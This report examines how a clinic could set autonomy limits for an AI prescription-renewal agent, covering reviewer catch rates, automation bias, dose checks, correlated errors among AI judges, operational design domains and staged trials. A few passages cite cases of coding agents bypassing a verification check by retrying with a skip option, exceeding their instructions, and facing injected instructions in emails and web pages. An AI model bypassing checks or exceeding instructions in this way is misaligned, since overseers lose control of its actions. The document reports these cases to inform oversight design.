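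In a linked experiment, 101 doctors wrote plans for some of the cases with and without AI help. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone, partly because the doctors left out good suggestions the model had given them. Useful advice from the model also went unused in the Oxford-led experiment.

More than 80% of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. An autonomy limit that only lists forbidden actions won't catch these. A rule against renewing blood thinners without approval will stop a dangerous renewal, but it won't stop an agent from correctly renewing a blood pressure tablet and failing to notice that the patient's kidney test is a year overdue. The clinic therefore has to include overdue tests and missing follow-ups in its own test cases and score the agent on whether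 it raises them.

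## What human review and automatic checks add

Most autonomy limits require a person to approve certain actions, so their value depends on how many mistakes that person catches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

If the system fails at rate f and the reviewer catches a share d of its failures, the remaining failure rate is

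f × (1 − d)

A prescription renewal system that fails on 2% of requests makes 200 mistakes in 10,000. A doctor who catches 70% of them stops 140, and the other 60 reach patients, a failure rate of 0.6%. To lower that rate to 0.1%, the doctor would have to catch 95% of the mistakes.

### Break-even with an imperfect reviewer

The earlier break-even rate, 1 − c/H, assumed that review catches every error. A reviewer who catches a share d prevents only (1 − p) × d × H of harm per request on average, where p is the system's success rate and H is the cost of a failure that gets through. Review pays for itself only if this is more than its cost c, so acting alone is cheaper once p is above

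p* = 1 − c/(dH)

With a $20 review and a $20,000 failure, the results are:

| Share of mistakes the doctor catches | Break-even success rate | Mistakes reaching patients in 10,000 reviewed renewals, for a 99% system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 70% | 99.86% | 30 |
| 10% | 99% | 90 |
| 5% | 98% | 95 |

If the doctors catch only 5% of mistakes, each review costs $20 and prevents $10 of harm, so under the formula the 99% system should act alone. But the system is no safer than before, and without review 100 mistakes would reach patients instead of 95. The required rate has dropped only because the review is not worth its cost. The clinic should spend that money on a better check. If 100 mistakes would exceed the clinic's absolute limit, 95 probably would too, in which case neither arrangement is acceptable.

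### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even for the same reviewer, the share d tends to fall as the system improves. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If doctors reviewing renewals behaved the same way, a system that failed on 10% of requests would still have a failure rate of 1.6% after review, and one that failed on 1% would have a rate of 0.3%. Cutting the system's mistakes to a tenth would therefore cut the mistakes that reach patients only to about a fifth.

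Checking prescriptions differs from reading images, but the low-prevalence effect isn't confined to laboratory volunteers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that clinicians missed cancers on mammograms when 1% of cases had cancer, but clinicians found the same cancers when half the cases did. The clinicians in the 1% condition believed they were assessing real patients, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are also susceptible and that the effect has been hard to reduce.

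A better system may also bring more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. Harmful approvals then rise by half. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer also has a third of the time per application.

Paying reviewers to stay alert also gets more expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that people have little incentive to keep looking for errors that hardly ever appear. A doctor who has approved 500 correct renewals in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will usually be right.

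### Doctors given faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

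The doctors with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases, including three without planted errors. If the planted errors made no difference to those three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points. The effect on doctors who read the suggestions was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

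In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 exam questions each. They then showed the physicians the answers and sources from an AI system called CORA and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so we can also estimate d from the published counts, at about 34%. The doctor had been right at first in 48 of the 92 and kept that answer in 31. In the 44 where the doctor had also been wrong at first, none of them found the right answer afterwards.

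CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, more often than the doctors who had seen its answers. The formula f(1 − d) leaves out the errors that reviewers add, and here the doctors' final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. Such errors matter less for renewals, where a wrong refusal usually leads to a phone call. Review can therefore prevent harm even if it makes decisions less accurate overall.

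Citations made doctors more likely to accept CORA's mistakes. When doctors who had first answered correctly saw a wrong answer from CORA, 23 of 25 kept their own answer if they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's, but only 8 of 23 did if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the source more generously.

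Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

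One remedy is to have the doctor decide before seeing the system's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But a doctor who works out every renewal from scratch saves no time, so the clinic could do this only for a small share of requests.

Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

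### What users of AI agents approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

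Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may work well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. Only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's API appeared irreversible. Intervening works less well for prescriptions, which are harder to undo. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

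Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 testers and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

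Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. But 25% of real sessions started with permission requests switched off, and d is zero for actions taken while they were off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns. Still, the clinic would probably get more careful reviews if it asked a doctor to check ten doubtful renewals a day rather than every renewal.

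The clinic can measure d for its own doctors by planting wrong decisions in the queue, provided that none can take effect. If the doctors catch 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 60% to 79%. The planted errors should be rare, or they will make the doctors more alert than usual. With a real failure rate of 1%, adding one planted error per hundred renewals doubles the number of errors a doctor sees.

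### Checks that follow a fixed rule

Engineers often prefer a simple device that makes a dangerous action impossible, such as an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a machine's guard. The clinic could similarly use a small program, separate from the language model, that checks each dose against a table of maximums by drug, age and kidney function and blocks any order above the limit.

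Such a program is much easier to verify than an agent. A pharmacist can read every row of the table, and a tester can try doses just above and below each limit. If the dose limit works, an overdose proposed by the agent won't reach a patient. For that kind of failure, the clinic mainly needs evidence about the program and its data, rather than 300,000 clean renewals from the agent.

Automatic checks catch only failures that somebody can write a rule for. If overdoses make up 40% of the agent's dangerous errors, a perfect dose limit catches 40% of those errors (d = 40%). It won't block a normal dose of the wrong drug. Another rule could block renewals when a kidney test is overdue, but no list of rules will cover every dangerous error.

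The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that retried a command after it failed a preliminary check, this time with an option that skipped verification. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and proposes that each level of autonomy should have its own set of checks that the agent can't bypass. It reports fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change the network.

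Fixed rules can also reduce the number of human approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to resist malicious instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. The system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and a program checks the labels before any consequential action. Actions that comply with the rules go ahead, and a person decides on the rest. On one benchmark, the agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier design with the same kind of protection.

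Part of the saving comes from asking the user better questions, such as whether to approve an email containing ten tasks rather than each task separately. But the labels don't protect against an honest mistake about a dose, so the clinic would need both the labels and the dose limit.

### When both layers miss the same failure

Suppose a doctor catches a share d₁ of failures and an automatic check catches a share d₂. If their misses are independent, the remaining failure rate is

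f × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

If f is 2%, d₁ is 70% and d₂ is 90%, 0.06% of renewals contain a mistake that reaches the patient. That is six in 10,000, compared with 60 when the doctor's review is the only check.

Now suppose that 10% of the system's failures have a cause that neither layer can detect. For example, the agent, the automatic check and the doctor may all rely on an old kidney result in the patient's record. Of the 200 failures, these 20 all get through. The other 180 are as likely to be caught as before, and about five of them get through. The total is about 25, four times the figure for independent layers.

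More checks of the same kind hardly help. If the clinic adds a third check that catches 90% of failures, the number of mistakes falls from six to less than one when all misses are independent, but only from 25 to between 20 and 21 with the 10% shared cause. To go lower, the clinic needs a check that uses a different source of information, such as a call to the laboratory for the latest result.

### One AI checking another

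A language model can check things that no dose table covers, such as whether a renewal makes sense given the notes from the last visit. But it may have the same blind spots as the agent, since there is a lot of evidence that models share them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

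Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. This rises to a maximum of 5% if the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

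Choosing models from different families gives only limited protection against shared errors. In tests that read the internal activations of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the example above, the lower correlation would reduce shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the figure for independent errors. In the study's data, with one method of reading the activations, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

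Adding more judges provides little extra information when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Using a different type of model does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised decision models were correlated with those of language models.

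A checker with some shared blind spots can still be far better than a tired person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI auditor's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, so using both can be safer than using either alone. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this view. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, 110 were missed by both the automatic check and the testers, slightly more than the about 100 expected if their misses were independent.

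The check in Claude Code is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises careful human review for high-stakes changes.

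Two layers can each have a high catch rate and still miss many of the same failures, so the clinic has to measure how often the second layer catches failures that the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If a clinic's doctors showed the same pattern, a clinic that assumed 15% for both groups would expect them to catch about three times as many of the remaining errors as they do.

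Planted errors can provide this evidence too. If the clinic plants 299 errors and none gets past both layers, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such errors would. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the clinic should include errors that arise from likely shared causes, such as outdated kidney results and ambiguous letters. Planting only altered doses would mostly test the dose limit.

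Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The clinic asks two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "this dose is above the recommended maximum" and "this dose is not above the recommended maximum", putting each statement to each model separately. If both models accept both statements, both have certainly made the same error. But if both accept only the false statement, the clinic can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so the test can prove that shared errors exist but can't rule them out.

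## Defining where the system may operate

A doctor or a dose limit can catch a mistake only after the agent has made it. The clinic can prevent some mistakes by keeping the agent away from requests it handles badly, for example by sending every blood thinner renewal to a doctor. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have formalized this idea as the operational design domain (ODD), a specification of the conditions a system was designed for and may operate in.

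### The idea in automated driving

The term "operational design domain" comes from SAE International's standard J3016. The 2018 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, always by the same roads.

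A domain belongs to one feature of a vehicle, so the same car can have one domain for motorway traffic jams and another for parking. J3016 also grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5 and calls the combination of a level and a domain a "usage specification". An autonomy limit also combines a level with a domain.

In the standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. The clinic's equivalents in the last column are only rough.

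| Group | On the road | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, junctions, signs, roadworks | The record system and the list of available drugs |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust, light, data connection | Whether the laboratory link works and the record is complete |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | The patient's health and other staff who edit the record |

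ISO 34503 requires objective boundaries, because "light rain" can mean different things to a manufacturer and a city council. It also distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which covers the conditions where somebody wants to use the system. For example, a supplier may have designed a renewal agent for records in English, while some of the clinic's patients have records in Spanish. Those patients are in the target domain but outside the design domain, so the clinic needs another arrangement for them.

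### Detecting an exit and stopping safely

According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a vehicle's makers must show that it drives safely inside its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't show enough safety within the domain, they may have to narrow it.

ISO 34503 doesn't cover how to monitor operating conditions. A vehicle can do this using maps, weather data, cameras and diagnostics of its own sensors. It also needs a margin so that it can respond before conditions become unsafe, as EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* points out.

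*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) works through the example of a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The analysis starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces it back to conditions that could cause it, such as fog, poor light or high speed. Each condition has measurable boundaries. Fog, for instance, has five grades, and the worst is visibility below 60 metres. As the car drives, it compares its sensor readings with these boundaries and combines the readings into a score for how reliable its object detector is at that moment.

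Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the boundaries automatically, using results from simulated drives. A person should review the output, because two of their published rules contradict each other. For the same range of light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour.

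SAE International's *J3016* (2021) calls the response to leaving the operating domain the fallback. At level 3, the system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If a system for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene, for example, the driver takes the wheel and steers around the crash. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without depending on a person. *J3016* defines this as a "stable, stopped condition". A car might pull over to the shoulder, park with its hazard lights on and call for help. The system may briefly operate outside its domain while it does this.

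These ideas now have some legal force. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Their test environments, including simulations, must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

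### How the domain changes the failure rate

Without the number of cases and the severity term, the earlier formula for expected harm gives the failure rate in use:

F = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

As before, wᵢ is the share of cases of type i, and fᵢ is the failure rate on that type. In an invented example, the clinic's requests might break down as follows:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
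|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (a stable patient on a few drugs) | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Complex (a patient on many drugs) | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Post-hospital (a patient discharged in the past month) | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.38% |

In 10,000 requests, the agent makes 38 mistakes, and 20 of them come from the 100 post-hospital requests. If the clinic sends those 100 to a doctor, the agent makes 18 mistakes in the other 9,900, a failure rate of 0.18%. Removing 1% of the agent's work more than halves its failure rate. If the clinic also sends the complex requests to doctors, the rate falls to 0.1%, which just meets the break-even success rate of 99.9%. The agent is no better than before, and doctors now handle 1,000 requests, so patients benefit only if the doctors make fewer mistakes on those requests than the agent would.

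The same agent would have a different failure rate on a benchmark with a different mix of requests, as in the earlier example of patients with changed kidney function. The rate would be 7.0% with equal numbers of the three types, and 0.11% with 99% routine requests, 1% complex ones and no post-hospital ones.

Narrowing the domain also makes the failure rate less sensitive to changes in the mix of requests, because the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst type of request included. Suppose post-hospital requests rise to 3% of the total during a bad winter. If the agent handles them, its failure rate doubles to about 0.78%. If the clinic excludes them, the rate stays at 0.18%, and no mix of routine and complex requests could raise it above 1%.

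These figures assume that the clinic recognises every post-hospital request. If it recognises only 80% of them, the agent gets the other 20 and makes about four more mistakes, for a failure rate of 0.22%. The real rate could be higher, because a discharge is easiest to miss when the hospital's letter hasn't arrived, and the agent then also has the least information about the patient's new drugs.

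### Sampling tests from a model of the domain

Wiesbrock, whose sample-size formula appeared earlier, proposes describing a domain as a probability distribution and drawing the test cases from it. The example is an image classifier that recognises cats more reliably than dogs. Two testers using different mixes of cats and dogs measure its accuracy as 94% and 86%, while on the mix found in Germany its accuracy is 90.7%.

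Two kinds of animal are easy to count, but a railway line has far too many combinations of track, weather, signals and traffic for anyone to estimate the frequency of each. Wiesbrock's method, published in September 2026, builds the distribution from simpler estimates:

1. Experts list what can occur in the domain and divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
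2. They estimate how often each class occurs and describe how the properties are related. For instance, regional lines have more sharp curves than high-speed lines.
3. Software turns these estimates into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that assigns a probability to every combination.
4. Developers and future users check the model with the help of simple simulations. They then agree on the required failure rate, the confidence level and any groups that need separate results.
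5. The software draws test cases according to their probability and fills in exact values. A "fast" vehicle, defined as one going 50 to 150 km/h, might become one going 87 km/h.
6. Testers turn the cases into realistic scenes, run the system on them and compare the failure rate with the limit.

Ideally, the experts keep dividing the classes until every case within a class is about equally likely to cause a failure. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic domain and recommends making the model as fine-grained as possible. The clinic's "routine" type could still include a small group of patients for whom the agent often fails.

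The number of tests depends on the required failure rate and on how often the testers are willing to reach the wrong verdict. The earlier figures of about 2,000 and 20,000 tests allowed a 20% chance of rejecting a system that fails half as often as the limit allows. If the testers reduce that chance to 5%, Wiesbrock's formula gives these numbers:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed |
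|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,130 |
| 0.1% | about 31,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | more than 3 billion |

The last row uses the limit in Wiesbrock's example of a train system that has to detect people on the track. Nobody can stage three billion such encounters, so the method relies on simulation for strict limits, and its results then depend on the quality of the simulated images. They also depend on the experts' estimates of how often each condition occurs. If the experts put dense fog at 0.1% of journeys when it is really 1%, more tests will make the result more precise but won't correct the error. So far, a research project has used a rudimentary model to generate railway test cases, but the method has not yet had a detailed trial on a specific AI system.

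The clinic has an easier task, because a random sample of its own recent requests already has the right mix. A model would help with cases that are rare in such a sample. With a model, the clinic could fix one property, such as changed kidney function, and let everything else vary as it does among those patients. It could also estimate the mix for a nursing home it plans to take on, before any requests arrive.

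### Domains for language-model agents

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose language model also needs a domain, because nobody can assess its risks for every conceivable use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

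Khlaaf's taxonomy describes the domain of an AI system under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. For each intended use, assessors go through combinations of these, look for hazards, and rate the severity and likelihood of each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data lacks certain groups of patients may classify a cancer on darker skin as benign.

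The taxonomy is useful for finding hazards before release, but it doesn't give the clinic a way to tell whether a given request is inside the domain. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose checking the domain while the agent works. Their example is a care-home robot, directed by a language model, that has to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. Its plan goes through three layers of checks:

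- The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's policies. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure has restricted access.
- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

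Each layer's guarantee holds only if the previous layer's guarantee does. If the robot leaves its domain, the guarantees about its movements no longer apply, however physically capable it is.

Bensalem and colleagues keep the physical conditions familiar from driving and add two kinds that matter more in institutions, one covering authorisation and policy and the other covering social norms such as privacy. They also define an "autonomy envelope" for use inside the domain, which sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the maximum number of steps before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink when conditions get worse, so the system can be restricted without being stopped completely. If the laboratory link became slow, for example, the clinic could let its agent prepare renewals but not issue them.

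The chance that the whole system stays safe is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F mean that the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers hold. If each factor is 99.9%, the product is about 99.7%. A clinic that needs 99.9% overall would therefore need about 99.97% from each layer. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, partly because each step in a run depends on the steps before it. Their paper sketches an architecture and doesn't test one, so its main practical use to the clinic is as a guide to what a domain should contain.

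### A sample domain for the renewal agent

The clinic could define its domain as follows. The values are invented, and doctors and pharmacists would have to set the real ones.

| Part of the domain | Rule |
|---|---|
| Drugs | Forty named drugs for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, an underactive thyroid or hay fever. Blood thinners, opioids and sleeping pills always go to a doctor. |
| Patients | Aged 18 to 79, not pregnant, on no more than five regular drugs, on the same dose for at least a year, and with no hospital stay in the past 60 days. |
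| Data required | An allergy list, a current list of drugs, and a result from the past year for every test that the drug requires. |
| Tools allowed | Read this patient's record, renew an existing prescription at the same dose for up to 90 days, send one of six fixed messages, or pass the request to a doctor. |
| Exit conditions | Any rule above fails or the agent can't check it. The patient mentions a new symptom, a side effect or another drug. Two records disagree. The agent's confidence is below the cut-off. |
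| Fallback | Issue nothing, put the request in a doctor's queue with the reason, and mark it urgent if the patient has less than three days' supply. |

(The drug lists in the Utah pilots are a real example of the first row.)

A good way to find such rules is to trace hazards back to their causes, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do. For instance, relying on an old kidney test could lead to a dangerous renewal, so the domain requires a recent test.

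An ordinary program outside the agent can check ages, dates, doses and drug names. It should check them when the request arrives and again just before the renewal takes effect, in case a pharmacist has changed the record in between. Recognising a side effect in a patient's message takes a language model or a person, and either will sometimes miss one. The clinic should therefore include requests from outside the domain in its tests, as ISO 34503 recommends for vehicles. As in the earlier tests, handing over 299 varied requests without a mistake would support an error rate below 1%.

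Every condition also reduces the number of requests the agent can handle. If each of ten independent conditions holds for 95% of requests, all ten hold for only about 60%, and the other 40% go to a doctor. Before adopting a rule, the clinic should count how many past requests the rule would have excluded.

The fallback needs as much thought as the rules. Stopping is fairly safe for a car parked on the shoulder, but it may not be for a patient left without tablets. During opening hours, the agent can work like a level 3 vehicle, with a doctor ready to take over. On a Friday night no doctor is available, so the agent needs a fallback that is safe without a human until Monday, as a level 4 vehicle would. For some drugs, the safest fallback might be a seven-day emergency supply. The agent would then be prescribing outside its domain, much as a car may drive briefly outside its own to reach the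 shoulder, and the clinic would need separate evidence that this is safe.

### The objection that language is open-ended

Nobody can list everything a patient might write, which makes it hard to define where the system may operate. Engineers can measure rain and visibility for a vehicle, but no instrument can determine whether a patient who writes "my ankles are a bit puffy" is making small talk or reporting a side effect of a blood pressure tablet. Bensalem and colleagues agree that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, and note that researchers still lack a suitable measure of the distance between meanings. According to ISO 34503, no practical definition will cover every condition a vehicle may meet either, so the standard calls for a fallback.

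The usual reply is that an organisation can limit an agent's actions even when it can't limit what the agent reads. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of fixed rules for agents, gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that can use only reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refunds.

In *Mozi* (2026), a system of agents for drug discovery, an agent that searches the literature has no permission to start expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent so that it can return only the types of action its role permits.

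This reply works well for the renewal agent because, whatever a patient writes, the agent can only renew the prescription, send a fixed message or pass the request on. It can't prescribe an opioid or double a dose. Mistakes can have many causes, but nearly all the harmful ones are renewals that a doctor should have reviewed first. The clinic can estimate how often these happen from a sample of its own requests.

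Limiting a system by listing the tools it may use works less well when a single tool allows almost anything. An agent that can run any command on a computer has a short list of tools but a practically unlimited range of actions. Free text causes the same problem, because an agent that can write its own messages could tell a patient to stop taking a drug. The sample domain avoids this by allowing only six fixed messages.

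A permitted action can also be wrong. Renewing the tablet for the patient with puffy ankles breaks no rule about tools or doses, so the clinic still needs to measure how often the agent fails inside the domain. For requests that are hard to interpret, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain, since either is better than a confident error. The renewal agent could ask how long the ankles have been swollen, if one of its six messages allows that question, or pass the request to a doctor.

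Mistakes with discharge letters are harder to contain because they can be anywhere in the agent's written comparison. The clinic could let the agent read the letter and draft a list of differences, but give it no tool for changing prescriptions. A doctor would then make every change, and would need to check the letter as well as the list, because the list won't include any differences the agent missed.

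## Staged trials that widen autonomy step by step

If the clinic has chosen the domain well, it knows which renewals the agent may handle, but not how often the agent will fail on requests from real patients. A staged trial lets the clinic find out gradually. Doctors check everything at first, and the clinic then reduces the checking in steps, taking each step only if the results so far support it.

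### The stages and their gates

A full trial has four stages:

1. Silent running. The agent decides on real requests, but nobody acts on its decisions. Doctors handle the same requests without seeing its answers, and the clinic compares the two.
2. Approval before action. A doctor sees each decision and has to agree before a renewal goes out.
3. Review afterwards. The agent issues renewals alone, and a doctor checks every one of them soon after, for example within a day.
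4. Sampling. A doctor checks a random share of the renewals.

Silent running can't harm patients or sway the doctors, but any questions the agent asks go unanswered, as they do when replaying old requests. Approval before action solves that, though doctors who see the agent's answer first will accept some of its mistakes. Review afterwards is reasonable only if a day is soon enough to prevent harm. A doctor can phone a patient the next morning about an unsuitable hay fever tablet, but an overdose may have done its damage by then.

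Between one stage and the next there is a gate, and the clinic has to settle four things about it before the trial starts: what it will measure, how many cases it needs, what result counts as a pass, and what would stop the trial. The clinic might choose these gates:

| Gate | Measure | Minimum cases | Pass mark | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running to approval before action | Decisions that two doctors judge wrong | 208 | At most 5 | More than 5 wrong |
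| Approval before action to review afterwards | The same | 1,049 | At most 5 | More than 5 wrong, or one dangerous renewal |
| Review afterwards to sampling | The same | about 10,500 | At most 5 | More than 5 wrong, or one dangerous renewal |

By the formula for tests with a few failures, these results would show failure rates below 5%, 1% and 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a year, the three stages would take about a week, five and a half weeks and just over a year.

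The first limit can be loose because a doctor must still approve everything in the next stage. The second has to be stricter because the agent will then act before anyone reviews its decisions. An agent that still failed on 1% of requests would, on average, make its sixth mistake after about 600 renewals, and the clinic would end the stage there. A staged trial therefore limits how many patients are exposed to a bad agent, which a single test followed by full release doesn't do.

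### Why repeated looks raise the chance of a false pass

Results arrive every day during a trial, and moving to the next stage as soon as they look good enough makes it more likely that a system passes by luck. As the section on trials showed, if a 299-run test is extended to 473 runs after one failure, a system exactly at the 99% limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Suppose the clinic keeps going, allowing two failures in 628 runs, then three in 773, four in 913 and five in 1,049. Including the two earlier tests, a system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each of the six taken alone. If the clinic stops at the first pass, the system's overall chance of passing is about 13%, because its record varies by luck and each test gives it another chance to pass.

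Checks that can only end the trial give a bad system no extra chances to pass, so the clinic can look for dangerous renewals every hour.

A sequential test lets the clinic check the results after every request and still keep the chance of a false pass near 5%. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The clinic chooses two failure rates, one good and one unacceptable. After each request, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the good rate than at the unacceptable one. It passes the agent if this ratio gets high enough and stops the trial if it gets low enough.

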